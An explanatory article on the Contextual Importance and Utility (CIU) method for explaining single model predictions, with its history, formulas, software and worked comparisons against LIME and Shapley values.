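# Contextual Importance and Utility (CIU): how it explains single predictions, and how it compares with LIME and Shapley values

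## Explaining a single prediction: LIME, Shapley values and the origin of CIU

Contextual Importance and Utility (CIU) is a method for explaining single outputs of a computer model, such as the low score that a bank's system gave to one loan applicant. It belongs to explainable AI, the branch of artificial intelligence that aims to make such results understandable to people. Kary Främling, now a professor at Umeå University in Sweden, devised it in the 1990s. For each input, CIU gives two numbers between 0 and 1: how much changing that input could change the output, and how favourable its present value is. The two most popular methods of the same kind, LIME and Shapley values, give one signed score per input. Främling argues that this single score mixes two things a person would want to know separately. Defenders of Shapley values see it as an advantage that the scores add up exactly to the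 difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

Suppose a bank refuses a loan based on a model's output, and the applicant asks why. *Explainable AI without Interpretable Model* (Främling, 2020) gives this as a typical case, alongside rejection from a recruitment process. Handing over the model would not help the applicant. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) points out that a large neural network has so many coefficients that even someone who can read them all will struggle to see how a particular prediction came about. But anyone can run the model again with different inputs and see how the output changes.

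CIU, LIME and the general-purpose methods for estimating Shapley values are all *post hoc*, *model-agnostic* and *local*. Post hoc means that they explain an existing model without changing it. Model-agnostic means that they treat the model as a black box and need only its outputs, so the same procedure works for a neural network or a set of hand-written rules. Local means that they explain one prediction for one case (the *instance*) rather than the model's general logic. The inputs, such as income or age, are called *features*.

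Such an explanation describes the model, which may be wrong about the world. Garreau and von Luxburg recall a model for predicting death from pneumonia that gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma, probably because hospitals had treated those patients fastest. A good explanation of one of its predictions would show asthma lowering the predicted risk. This would describe the model accurately, and a doctor who saw it would recognize the medical error and know not to use the model.

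### LIME

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME). Their first example is a model that predicts flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor can compare this list with what they already know. LIME relies on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still be roughly linear near a single instance.

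1. LIME cuts the range of each numerical feature into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. It then makes many artificial instances. For each feature it picks a bin at random and draws a value inside that bin.
2. It runs the black box on all of these instances and records the outputs.
3. It weights each artificial instance by closeness to the real one. An instance that falls in a different bin on k features gets the weight exp(−k / 2ν²), where ν is an adjustable width. A small ν means that only near neighbours count.
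4. It fits a linear model to the weighted outputs. The inputs of this linear model are ones and zeros: 1 if the artificial instance falls in the same bin as the real one on that feature, 0 if it does not. The coefficients are the explanation.

Because of the bins, a LIME explanation refers to ranges, such as "income between 25,000 and 35,000". For text, the ones and zeros stand for words kept or deleted. Ribeiro and colleagues' general aim is to choose the simple model that minimises the weighted squared error plus a penalty for complexity. In their experiments, this penalty is a cap on the number of features with non-zero coefficients.

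An invented lending model with two features, income and debt, illustrates the results. Each feature is either low or high, and the four resulting kinds of applicant are equally common. The refused applicant has a low income and high debt.

| Income | Debt | Probability of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 0.20 (the refused applicant) |
| Low | Low | 0.60 |
| High | High | 0.80 |
| High | Low | 0.80 |

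If each difference from the refused applicant halves a row's weight, the four rows have weights of 1, ½, ½ and ¼. The best linear fit then starts at 0.98 and subtracts 0.47 for low income and 0.27 for high debt. The result is 0.24, slightly above the true 0.20, because debt matters in this model only when income is low, and no linear model can reproduce that. The coefficients also depend on the weighting. With equal weights they would be −0.40 and −0.20, and as the weight concentrates on the nearest rows they approach −0.60 and −0.40.

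Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if the black box is highly non-linear even close to the instance, there may be no faithful linear explanation, and they suggested reporting how well the linear model fits. Garreau and von Luxburg later derived what the default version of LIME converges to with many samples. They showed that when the black box is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to those of the black box, and features the black box does not use get zero. For models that split the input space into blocks, as decision trees do, they found artefacts that can mislead.

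### Shapley values and additive attribution

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way of dividing a joint gain among players according to what each adds to every possible coalition. In machine learning the features are the players and the prediction is the gain. Write F for the set of all n features, and v(S) for the output one would expect knowing only the features in the subset S. The Shapley value of feature i is

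φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all subsets S of F that leave out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in the expected output when feature i becomes known. The first is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. So the formula amounts to this: reveal the features one at a time, note how far the expected output moves when i appears, and average over every order.

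The lending model has two features, income and debt, so there are only two orders in which to add them. When we know neither, the expected output is the average of the four rows, 0.60. When we know only that income is low, it is the average of 0.20 and 0.60, or 0.40. When we know only that debt is high, it is the average of 0.20 and 0.80, or 0.50. When we know both, it is 0.20.

- Income first: income moves the output from 0.60 to 0.40 (−0.20), then debt moves it from 0.40 to 0.20 (−0.20).
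- Debt first: debt moves the output from 0.60 to 0.50 (−0.10), then income moves it from 0.50 to 0.20 (−0.30).

The averages are −0.25 for income and −0.15 for debt. They add up to −0.40, which is this applicant's 0.20 minus the average applicant's 0.60.

A set of n features has 2ⁿ subsets, which is over a million for twenty features, so in practice software estimates Shapley values from samples. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the best-known set of such methods, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

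In one case the formula collapses to something very simple. Suppose the model is a weighted sum, f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and the features are independent of each other. Learning the value of feature i then shifts the expected output by the same amount whatever else is known, so there is nothing left to average:

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average xᵢ).

If a model adds 0.01 to the score for every thousand euros of income, and the applicant earns 30,000 where the average is 40,000, the Shapley value of income is 0.01 × (30 − 40) = −0.10. An applicant with exactly average income gets zero for income, however large the weight. (Lundberg and Lee's statement of this result gives b as the starting point. For the scores to add up, it has to be the average prediction, which equals b when, for example, every feature averages zero.)

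Lundberg and Lee also noticed that several existing methods produce explanations of the same form. They defined the family of *additive feature attribution* methods as those whose explanation is a linear function of binary variables:

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_M z′_M.

Each z′ is 1 if a feature, or a simplified version of it, is present and 0 if it is absent. The number φ₀ is the baseline, and each φᵢ is the score of one feature. LIME fits the definition because it produces a linear model over ones and zeros, and Shapley values fit it too. For the refused applicant, the Shapley explanation is 0.60 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.20, and the LIME explanation is 0.98 − 0.47 − 0.27 = 0.24. The Shapley baseline is the average prediction, while LIME's is the fitted value for someone with neither a low income nor high debt.

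Researchers use different names for φᵢ. Lundberg and Lee call it both "effect" and "importance", and Främling (2022), in *Contextual Importance and Utility*, observes that most authors use such words interchangeably. He calls φᵢ *influence*, a signed score for how far a feature moves the output above or below a baseline, and uses "importance" for a different concept.

### Input-output plots

An input-output plot is a simpler way to study a prediction. It shows how the output changes when one feature varies and all the others keep their present values. For the refused applicant, whose debt stays high in the income plot, the output is 0.20 at low income and 0.80 at high income. In the debt plot, income stays low, and the output is 0.20 at high debt and 0.60 at low debt. The differences, 0.60 for income and 0.40 for debt, are the values that LIME's coefficients approach when only the nearest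 neighbours count. The plots use neither other applicants nor an average prediction. For someone with a high income, the debt plot would be flat at 0.80.

CIU calculates importance and utility from the lowest, highest and current outputs on such a plot. They are called *contextual* because the plot depends on the values that stay fixed. Främling (2024), in *Contextual Importance and Utility in Python*, shows this with a model of survival on the Titanic, using an eight-year-old boy travelling alone whose predicted chance of survival is 61%. Främling varies age and number of siblings together, which gives a surface instead of a curve. At the boy's age, having one sibling gives a higher predicted chance of survival than having none, although the reverse is true at most other ages.

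Främling (2023), in *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, mentions "ceteris paribus" and "what-if" plots as other names for essentially the same plots. His 2024 paper adds individual conditional expectation plots and partial dependence plots. Partial dependence plots are not quite equivalent, however, because they average the curves of many instances and so lose the context that matters in CIU.

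### From waste sites to explainable AI

CIU began in decision support for choices that involve many criteria. Anjomshoae, Främling and Najjar (2019), in *Explanations of Black-Box Model Predictions by Contextual Importance and Utility*, describe the original problem, which was to choose a waste disposal site in the Rhône-Alpes region of France from more than 3,000 candidates using 15 criteria. Whoever made the choice would have to justify it to the people living nearby. The project tried established methods that score each site as a weighted sum, and a rule-based expert system. All of these required experts, politicians and other parties to agree on the weights or rules, which anyone unhappy with the result could call subjective. A neural network could learn the preferences from existing sites, but it didn't provide the criterion weights that had made the older methods easy to explain.

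Främling took two concepts from the weighted sum, the importance of a criterion and the utility of a value. In a weighted sum, a criterion's importance is its weight. A value's utility is how good it is for the decision. In a neural network, both can change with the circumstances, much as the importance of warm clothes depends on the weather.

Främling's papers give different dates for this idea because they refer to different documents. The 2024 paper traces CIU to his July 1992 thesis on neural networks as tools for fuzzy decision support, written for the D.E.A., a French postgraduate diploma, at INSA de Lyon. The 2022 paper dates the original proposal to 1995. *Comparison of Contextual Importance and Utility with LIME and Shapley Values* (Främling, Westberg and colleagues, 2021) gives the same year, citing as the first presentation a paper that Främling and D. Graillot gave at a neural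 network conference in Paris in October 1995. Anjomshoae and colleagues credit his doctoral thesis of March 1996, whose title Umeå University's *XAI* page translates as *Learning and Explaining Preferences with Neural Networks for Multiple Criteria Decision Making*. The formal definitions date from that thesis and from a workshop paper given in Brighton in April 1996.

The Brighton workshop was about extracting rules from trained neural networks, which was the usual way to explain a network at the time. Thrun derived if-then rules from a network in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1995) presented TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a network and builds a decision tree that approximates it. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995)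 already reviewed work of this kind. These methods all aimed to produce a readable substitute for the whole network. CIU also queries the network, but only around the case being explained, and it doesn't build a substitute. Anjomshoae and colleagues give two reasons for not extracting rules: the number of rules tends to grow extremely large, and the explanation for any given case can only show which rules apply.

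According to Främling and colleagues, no paper on CIU appeared between 1996 and 2019, and other researchers seem not to have noticed the method. LIME and SHAP appeared in those years and became the standard tools for explaining single predictions. Främling founded a research team on explainable AI at Umeå in 2017. He reintroduced CIU in a paper with Anjomshoae and Najjar, which they presented at a workshop in Montreal in May 2019. The paper reused data on 113 cars from the doctoral thesis and added a neural network that classifies iris flowers. The 2021 comparison derived a signed influence score from CIU's two numbers so that its results could be shown alongside those of LIME and Shapley values.

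## How CIU calculates importance and utility

The weighted sum from which Främling took importance and utility belongs to multi-attribute utility theory. This branch of decision theory deals with choices between options that are better in some respects and worse in others, such as a cheap car with little room in it. The theory gives each option a total utility between 0 and 1:

u = w₁u₁(x₁) + w₂u₂(x₂) + … + wₙuₙ(xₙ).

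Here xᵢ is the option's value on criterion i, such as the price of the car. The utility function uᵢ turns that value into a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The importances are the weights wᵢ, which add up to 1.

In his 2022 paper, Främling traces utility functions to a 1947 proof that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms has such a function. Writing the function as a simple sum also requires, roughly, that how much a car buyer cares about price does not depend on how roomy the car is. CIU keeps the concepts of importance and utility but drops this extra condition, because most models that need explaining do not satisfy it.

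### A student's average grade

Främling explains the terms with a student's average grade. The credits for a course are its importance, and the student's mark, as a fraction of the maximum, is its utility. With some invented numbers:

| Course | Credits | Weight | Mark | Weight × mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 15 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| History | 9 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| French | 6 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

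The total is 0.73. A university that grades from 4 to 10 would report this as 4 + 6 × 0.73 = 8.38.

This calculation does not produce an influence, which requires comparing the student's marks with a baseline, normally the average marks of other students. If the average mark in statistics is 0.70, the influence of statistics is 0.50 × (0.60 − 0.70) = −0.05, which is its Shapley value.

Now suppose that the student doesn't know the credits, but has a web page that calculates the average for any marks. With the other marks unchanged, entering 0 for statistics gives an average of 0.43, and entering 1 gives 0.93. The difference, 0.50, is the weight of statistics. The student's real average, 0.73, is 60% of the way from 0.43 to 0.93, which matches the student's statistics mark of 0.60. CIU applies the same procedure to any model.

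### The formulas

Take one instance and one feature i. Let yminᵢ and ymaxᵢ be the lowest and highest outputs on the feature's input-output plot. Let y be the present output, and let MIN and MAX be the ends of the model's whole output range. Then:

CIᵢ = (ymaxᵢ − yminᵢ) / (MAX − MIN)

CUᵢ = (y − yminᵢ) / (ymaxᵢ − yminᵢ)

φᵢ = CIᵢ × (CUᵢ − CU_ref)

CI is contextual importance, CU is contextual utility and φ is contextual influence. CU_ref, the reference utility, is the value of CU that counts as neutral. It is 0.5 by default.

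- A CI of 0 means that changing the feature does nothing to the output in this context. A CI of 1 means that the feature alone can move the output across its whole range.
- A CU of 0 means that the feature has the worst value it could have in this context, and a CU of 1 means that it has the best.
- Contextual influence runs from −0.5 to 0.5 with the default reference. At −0.5 the feature controls the whole output range and has its worst value. At 0.5 it controls the whole range and has its best value. It is 0 if the feature has no importance, and also if its utility is exactly neutral.

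In the input-output plots for the refused loan applicant, the predicted probability varied by 0.60 across income values and by 0.40 across debt values. Probabilities range from 0 to 1, so these are also the CI values. Both features have their worst value, so both CU values are 0. CU can be 0 even though the predicted probability is 0.20, because it compares the output only with the outputs that changing that one feature could produce. The influences are −0.30 for income and −0.20 for debt.

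The formula for CU is undefined when CI is 0. For an applicant with a high income, debt makes no difference, so ymin and ymax are equal and CU is 0 divided by 0. In an earlier release of the R package, Främling (2019) set CU to 0 in such cases. A reader who looked only at CU would think the applicant had the worst possible level of debt, when any level would give the same result. The influence is still correct, because multiplying by a CI of 0 makes it 0.

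Contextual influence has the same shape as the Shapley value of a weighted sum, wᵢ × (xᵢ − average xᵢ). CI replaces the weight, CU replaces the feature's value, and a fixed reference replaces the average. With a reference of 0.5 it also simplifies to

φᵢ = (y − midpoint of yminᵢ and ymaxᵢ) / (MAX − MIN).

This score is the distance of the present output from the midpoint of the outputs the feature could produce, as a share of the whole output range. The 2021 comparison and the 2022 paper scale it to run from −1 to 1, so their influences are twice as large as those from the later formula used here. The R package can also use another instance's CU as the reference, as Främling notes in its manual. This gives a contrastive score, which shows how far a feature favours one applicant over another.

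### Turning outputs into utilities

Strictly, CI and CU are defined using the utility of the output rather than the output itself. For a classifier the two are the same, since Främling takes the predicted probability as the utility. A model that predicts a quantity, such as a price, needs a utility function to map its outputs to a scale from 0 to 1. Främling restricts the theory to linear utility functions, u = Ay + b. The constants A and b then cancel out of the formulas, apart from the sign of A, so CI and CU can be calculated from the raw outputs.

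The sign of A depends on whether a person prefers high or low outputs. Främling and colleagues use the Boston Housing data, a standard benchmark in which the output is the median value of homes, from 5 to 50 thousand dollars. The utility is (y − 5) / 45 for someone who prefers high values and (50 − y) / 45 for a buyer who prefers low prices. A predicted value of 20 thousand dollars therefore has a utility of 0.33 for the person who prefers high values and 0.67 for the buyer.

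Suppose that the prediction is 20, and that changing the number of rooms could move it anywhere between 15 and 35. The importance of rooms is 20 / 45 = 0.44 for both people, because the width of the range does not depend on which end is better. The utility does depend on it. A seller is 5 out of 20 from the worst outcome, a CU of 0.25, while the buyer is 15 out of 20 from the worst outcome, a CU of 0.75. The 2022 paper covers both cases with one formula:

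CUᵢ = |y − yworstᵢ| / (ymaxᵢ − yminᵢ),

where yworst is ymin if high outputs are good and ymax if low outputs are good. Earlier definitions had only the first case. Neither the R package nor the Python package lists a utility function among its settings, so a buyer would have to convert the model's outputs first, or simply subtract CU from 1.

A linear utility function cannot represent a preference for middle values, as with blood pressure, where both high and low readings are bad. Främling says that the utility function could in principle have any shape that stays between 0 and 1, but he leaves nonlinear shapes out of the theory.

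### A model with known weights

In the 2022 paper, Främling checks the formulas on y = 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂, with both inputs between 0 and 1. At x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.8, the output is 0.77.

- Varying x₁ from 0 to 1 moves the output from 0.56 to 0.86. CI is 0.30, and CU is (0.77 − 0.56) / 0.30 = 0.7.
- Varying x₂ from 0 to 1 moves the output from 0.21 to 0.91. CI is 0.70, and CU is (0.77 − 0.21) / 0.70 = 0.8.

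The CI values equal the model's weights, and the CU values equal the inputs. The CI values would be the same at any other point because a linear model's slope is constant. Multiplying each CI by its CU and adding the results gives the model's output: 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.77.

CI matches the weights here only because both inputs have the same range and the weights add up to 1. In general, a linear model gives

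CIᵢ = |wᵢ| × rangeᵢ / Σₖ |wₖ| × rangeₖ.

If x₁ ranged from 0 to 5 instead, its CI would be 0.68 and that of x₂ would be 0.32, even though the weights would be the same. This is reasonable because x₁ could change the output more, but it makes CI depend on the range the user chooses.

CU can also recover a curved utility function. In his 2020 paper, Främling uses y = (√x₁ + x₂²) / 2, with both inputs again between 0 and 1. At x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.2, both features have a CI of 0.5. Their utilities are √0.1 ≈ 0.316 and 0.2² = 0.04, so x₂ has the lower utility even though its value is higher.

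### The sombrero function

The features in these two functions contribute separately. The example that Främling and colleagues work through in 2021 is a harder one, the "sombrero" function:

y = sin(r) / r, where r = √(x₁² + x₂²).

The output depends only on r, the distance from the centre. The function's graph looks like a hat, with a peak of 1 in the middle and a rippled brim around it. Both inputs run from −10 to 10, and over this square the output ranges from −0.217 to 1, a width of 1.217. The point to explain is (−7.5, −1.5), where r is √58.5, or about 7.65, and the output is 0.128.

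The first step is to hold x₂ at −1.5 and vary x₁. The point moves across the hat, passing close to the peak, and the output ranges from −0.217 to 0.664.

CI₁ = (0.664 + 0.217) / 1.217 = 0.724

CU₁ = (0.128 + 0.217) / (0.664 + 0.217) = 0.392

When x₁ stays at −7.5 and x₂ varies, the distance from the centre is never less than 7.5, so the point stays on the brim, where the ripples are small. The output ranges only from −0.0912 to 0.128.

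CI₂ = (0.128 + 0.0912) / 1.217 = 0.18

CU₂ = (0.128 + 0.0912) / (0.128 + 0.0912) = 1

At this point, x₁ is about four times as important as x₂. The value of x₁ is somewhat worse than neutral, and changing it could raise the output a lot. The value of x₂ is about as good as it can be, and changing it could only lower the output. The contextual influence is 0.724 × (0.392 − 0.5) = −0.078 for x₁ and 0.18 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.09 for x₂.

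The utility of 1 for x₂ is rounded from the 0.998 in Främling's 2022 paper. It is just below 1 because the output would be slightly higher, at 0.1284, if x₂ were about −1.85. The maximum of 0.664 for x₁ is slightly low. The curve peaks at sin(1.5) / 1.5 = 0.665, where x₁ = 0, and presumably no sampled value fell exactly there.

These importances hold only at this point. At the centre of the hat, changing either feature alone could move the output from 1 to −0.217, its full range, so both would have a CI of 1. Unlike in the linear model, the sum of CI × CU does not equal the utility of the output. At (−7.5, −1.5), the sum is 0.46, while the utility is (0.128 + 0.217) / 1.217 = 0.28. CI values also need not add up to 1, and for logical functions such as OR and XOR their sum can be 0 or 2.

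### Finding the lowest and highest outputs

Everything in CIU depends on ymin and ymax, and for a black box the only general way to find them is to try different inputs. The method is almost the same for a single feature and for a group of features that vary together. Främling describes the version in the Python package as follows:

1. For categorical features, such as a passenger's class on the Titanic, take every possible combination of categories.
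2. For numerical features, take every combination of lowest and highest values.
3. Combine the categories from step 1 with the values from step 2.
4. If this gives fewer samples than the user asked for (100 by default), fill up with random values between the limits, and with random categories.
5. Add the instance itself.

All other features keep the instance's values. The package runs the model on every sample and takes the lowest and highest outputs as ymin and ymax. For a single numerical feature such as age, it tries the lowest and highest ages, the passenger's own age and roughly a hundred random ages.

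Including the instance among the fixed samples ensures that the present output lies between ymin and ymax, so CU stays between 0 and 1. Including the two ends makes the result exact for any model whose output only rises or only falls as the feature increases, because its extremes are at the ends. If the output peaks between the ends, random sampling can miss the maximum, as it seems to have done with the sombrero.

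For a group of features, the R package's earlier source code sets each numerical feature to its lowest and highest value one at a time, leaving the others in the group unchanged. For y = 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂, the highest output occurs when both inputs are 1, and this code would get near that combination only by chance. A comment in the code lists the missing combinations as still to be added. The Python package tries every combination of lowest and highest values, though the number of combinations doubles with each numerical feature in the group.

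A user who knows something about the model can use a better method to find the extremes. A linear model needs only two samples per feature. The neural network in Främling's doctoral thesis had its extremes at or near the centres of its hidden units, which were known. The Python package lets users replace the default search, for example with one that tries only realistic inputs.

### Does CIU need a data set?

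In the conclusion of his 2022 paper, Främling lists as an advantage of CIU that it "does not need access to a data set." CIU needed none in that paper's experiments because the test functions had known input limits, such as 0 and 1, which it could use directly. The software for LIME and Shapley values needed data, so Främling had to generate a regular grid of points for it.

For a real model, CIU needs the lowest and highest value of every numerical feature, the possible categories of every categorical feature, and the minimum and maximum output. According to its documentation, the Python package py-ciu takes the input limits from a data set unless the user gives them directly. The documentation's example uses the training data. The R package works the same way, and its earlier source code stops with an error if it has neither limits nor data.

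Both packages use an output range of 0 to 1 for classifiers, but they differ for models that predict a quantity. The R code takes the lowest and highest values of the target in the training data. py-ciu uses 0 to 1 by default, and according to its documentation, the user has to supply the range for regression. Without that range, the number of rooms in the house price example above would get an importance of 20 instead of 0.44. The utility would still be right, because MIN and MAX appear only in the formula for CI.

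So the claim is true of the method, but in practice the limits usually come from the training data. Even then, CIU needs far less from the data than LIME does for its bins or Shapley values do for their averages. For the 13 input features in the Boston Housing data, CIU needs at most 26 input limits and two output limits. A bank could give an auditor numbers like these without handing over any customer's record. However, these limits are the most extreme values in the data, so one unusual customer can widen a range and change the importances.

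Främling also proves that CI always lies between 0 and 1, since changing one feature can't move the output over a wider range than changing all of them. The proof assumes that MIN and MAX are the true limits of the model's output. If they are taken from training data instead, a model that predicts beyond them can produce a CI above 1. The bar charts in the earlier R release cut such values off at 1, so the charts don't show when this happens. With classifiers, even all the features together can have a CI below 1. For one iris flower in the 2020 paper, varying all four measurements at once moved the predicted probability of the correct species across only 92% of the range from 0 to 1, giving a CI of 0.92.

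### Intermediate concepts

A model may have too many features to list. The Ames housing data, which describe houses sold in an American town, have about 80. People tend to think in broader terms, such as the condition of the house or its garage. In CIU, such a named group of features is an *intermediate concept*. The same formulas for CI and CU apply to it, but all the features in the group vary together while the rest stay fixed.

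CIU can also explain a concept by its parts. Let {I} be the features that make up the concept, and {i} a smaller group inside it, often a single feature. The importance of {i} for the concept is

CI({i}, {I}) = [ymax({i}) − ymin({i})] / [ymax({I}) − ymin({I})], where {i} ⊆ {I}.

This formula uses the output range of the larger group {I} instead of the whole output range. If {I} contains every feature, the formula gives the ordinary CI. The formula for CU stays the same because it does not use the whole output range.

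*R implementation of Contextual Importance and Utility for Explainable AI*, the R package's introduction on GitHub, uses the eight-year-old boy on the Titanic as a worked example. The model in this example gives him a 66.6% chance of survival. The vocabulary has two concepts that combine features. FAMILY covers the number of siblings or spouses on board and the number of parents or children, and WEALTH covers the passenger's class and fare.

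| What varies | Lowest output | Highest output | CI for survival | CI within FAMILY | CU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAMILY | 0.340 | 0.890 | 0.550 | – | 0.593 |
| Siblings or spouses (0) | 0.340 | 0.666 | 0.326 | 0.593 | 1 |
| Parents or children (0) | 0.666 | 0.890 | 0.224 | 0.407 | 0 |

FAMILY has a utility of 0.593, a little better than neutral, because having no siblings on board is the best value for this boy and having no parents on board is the worst. Siblings account for 0.593 of the output range that FAMILY can produce, and FAMILY accounts for 0.55 of the whole range, so the importance of siblings for survival is 0.593 × 0.55 = 0.326.

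WEALTH has an importance of 0.39 and a utility of 0.61. Within WEALTH, class has an importance of 0.508 and fare has 0.379. Groups of features like this need more samples than single features because there are more combinations to try. The GitHub example uses 1,000 samples for the concepts instead of the usual 100.

The user decides which features belong together, and can define different vocabularies for different people. A bank could explain the same model to a customer in terms of "finances" and "housing", and to a risk analyst in terms of individual ratios. The software does not check that the groupings make sense. In both packages, the smaller group should normally lie inside the larger one, but the calculation still runs if it does not, and the result can then be greater than 1.

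### Software

Främling first wrote CIU in Matlab. The main version today is the R package *ciu* (release 0.8, June 2025). It draws bar charts and input-output plots, and it can also express CI and CU in words. By default, it labels a feature "not important" if CI is at most 0.2 and "extremely important" if CI is above 0.8, with three labels in between. CU has a similar scale from "very bad" to "very good". For the boy on the Titanic, age has a CI of 0.708 and a CU of 0.87, so the output describes age as very important and eight years old as a very good value.

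Timotheus Kampik wrote most of the first version of py-ciu, and Vlad Apopei wrote most of the second in 2022. The current package is another rewrite, done at the end of 2023 to bring it into line with the R package. According to *Python implementation of the Contextual Importance and Utility (CIU) explainable AI method*, the introduction to version 0.5.0.1, the core development of CIU still takes place in R, and the Python package may lack some of the R functions. Separate R and Python packages explain how a model classifies images. Främling described these in late 2022 as proofs of concept.

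## The case for CIU: importance, utility and influence kept apart

CIU can produce a signed influence score, but Främling would rather people look at CI and CU. Importance and utility cannot be recovered from a single score that combines them.

Suppose that two loan applicants, Anna and Ben, both get a contextual influence of −0.10 for income:

| | CI | CU | Influence | Most that a change in income could add | Most it could take away |
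|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.20 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Ben | 1.00 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Anna's income is the worst it could be, but even the best income would add only 0.20 to her probability of approval. Ben's income is just below neutral, and the best income would add 0.60 to his. Ben might do well to apply again after a pay rise, while Anna should probably look at something other than her income, but neither could tell this from the influence score.

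Shapley values have the same ambiguity. In a weighted sum, a Shapley value of −0.10 for income could come from a weight of 0.01 per thousand euros and an income 10,000 euros below average, or from half that weight and an income 20,000 euros below average.

Some algebra shows what gets lost. Let G be the most that changing a feature could add to the output, and L the most that it could take away, both as shares of the whole output range. Then

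G = CI × (1 − CU) and L = CI × CU.

CI is G + L. With the default reference of 0.5, contextual influence is (L − G) / 2, so many different pairs of G and L give the same influence. CI is always at least twice the size of the influence, so a large influence implies a large CI, but a small influence is compatible with almost any CI. Influence scores near zero therefore reveal the least about importance, and readers are most likely to skip the features that have them.

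Common practice encourages them to skip these features. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes the convention for Shapley values, in which a score's absolute size stands for the feature's importance, the sign stands for its direction, and charts list the features in order of absolute size. Främling objects to this reading, calling influence "inadequate for outcome explanation purposes even for simple models" (Främling, 2022).

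### Null explanations

The clearest example is a model with four inputs between 0 and 1 and known weights:

f(x) = 0.4x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.2x₃ + 0.1x₄.

Främling explains the model's output for an instance where every input is 0.5. The output is also 0.5, which equals the average output. Each Shapley value is a weight multiplied by (0.5 − 0.5), so all four are zero. As with the earlier two-input linear model, the CI values equal the weights and the CU values equal the inputs. The last two columns below are averages over 50 runs of the software, and their small non-zero values are sampling error.

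| Feature | CI | CU | Contextual influence | Shapley value | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.004 | −0.003 |
| x₂ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.001 | 0.001 |
| x₃ | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.001 | 0.001 |
| x₄ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.001 | −0.002 |

In his 2024 paper, Främling calls such a result a "null explanation". It shows that the case is average, but not that x₁ matters four times as much as x₄. CI and CU show that every value is middling and that changing x₁ would make the most difference. Främling acknowledges that contextual influence produces null explanations too, so the example supports reporting CI and CU separately but gives no reason to prefer CIU's influence score to a Shapley value.

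Främling picked average instances for these experiments because they show the difference between importance and influence most clearly. Few real cases are average in every respect, but a single average feature is enough to mislead. His next example is a nonlinear function:

f(x) = 0.7x₁ sin(10x₁) + 0.3x₂ sin(10x₂) + x₃² + (2x₄⁴ − 1.5x₄²).

At the instance Främling explains, x₃ is 0.59, so x₃² contributes 0.348 to the output. The average contribution of x₃² is about a third, so its Shapley value is close to zero. Främling's estimate was 0.011, the smallest of the four in absolute size. But x₃² could contribute anything from 0 to 1, and its CI of 0.32 is the largest of the four. A chart sorted by absolute Shapley value would put x₃ at the bottom, even though it can change the output the most.

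Defenders of Shapley values reply that zero is the right answer if the question is how this case differs from the average. They also warn against reading a zero as "unused". *InstaSHAP* (2025) treats a feature's Shapley value as a function of the input, which can be zero at one point and vary widely elsewhere, and suggests checking the feature's overall importance by the variance of that function. Främling's own results also show that the linear model's importances can be found from the Shapley values of many cases. When he averaged the absolute Shapley values of 1,000 random instances and rescaled them to add up to 1, he got back the weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. But a loan applicant sees the explanation of only one case, and in a nonlinear model the average over other applicants may not apply to it.

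A Shapley value can also be zero because a feature raises the expected output when it joins some subsets of features and lowers it when it joins others. According to *Regional Explanations* (2026), these changes can cancel out, so a feature that affects the decision can score zero or close to it. *Null importance* (2026) adds that the meaning of a zero depends entirely on the definition of v(S), the value of knowing a subset. Nothing can cancel out in CI, because it is the width of a range.

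### The potential influence plot

Främling usually charts CI and CU in a *potential influence plot*. Each feature gets a transparent bar whose length is its CI, and a solid bar covers a share of it equal to the CU. The solid part is L, what the output could lose if the feature changed, and the part that stays transparent is G, what it could gain. For the four-feature linear model, the plot has four bars of decreasing length, each half solid.

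The example in the 2024 paper is again the eight-year-old boy on the Titanic, with a 61% chance of survival. The last two columns below are calculated from the printed CI and CU values.

| Feature (boy's value) | CI | CU | Could take away (solid) | Could add (transparent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (8) | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Sex (male) | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Parents or children (0) | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
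| Fare (72) | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Siblings or spouses (0) | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Class (first) | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

His age of eight accounts for almost all of his predicted chance, because that chance would fall to about zero at the least favourable age. The number of siblings has a contextual influence of only 0.01 with the default reference, but changing it could lower his chance by 9 percentage points or raise it by 7.

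The py-ciu package can also draw bars whose length shows the CI and whose colour shows the CU. Främling finds that this version does not show the potential effect of a change as clearly.

In earlier work he described the plot as "counterfactual" because it partly answers the question "what if?". A person refused credit could see which criteria would have the greatest effect if improved. But he concedes that the plot does not show what exact change to make, whether it is possible or what it would cost. In the Titanic example, the longest transparent bar is for the boy's sex, which the boy could not change.

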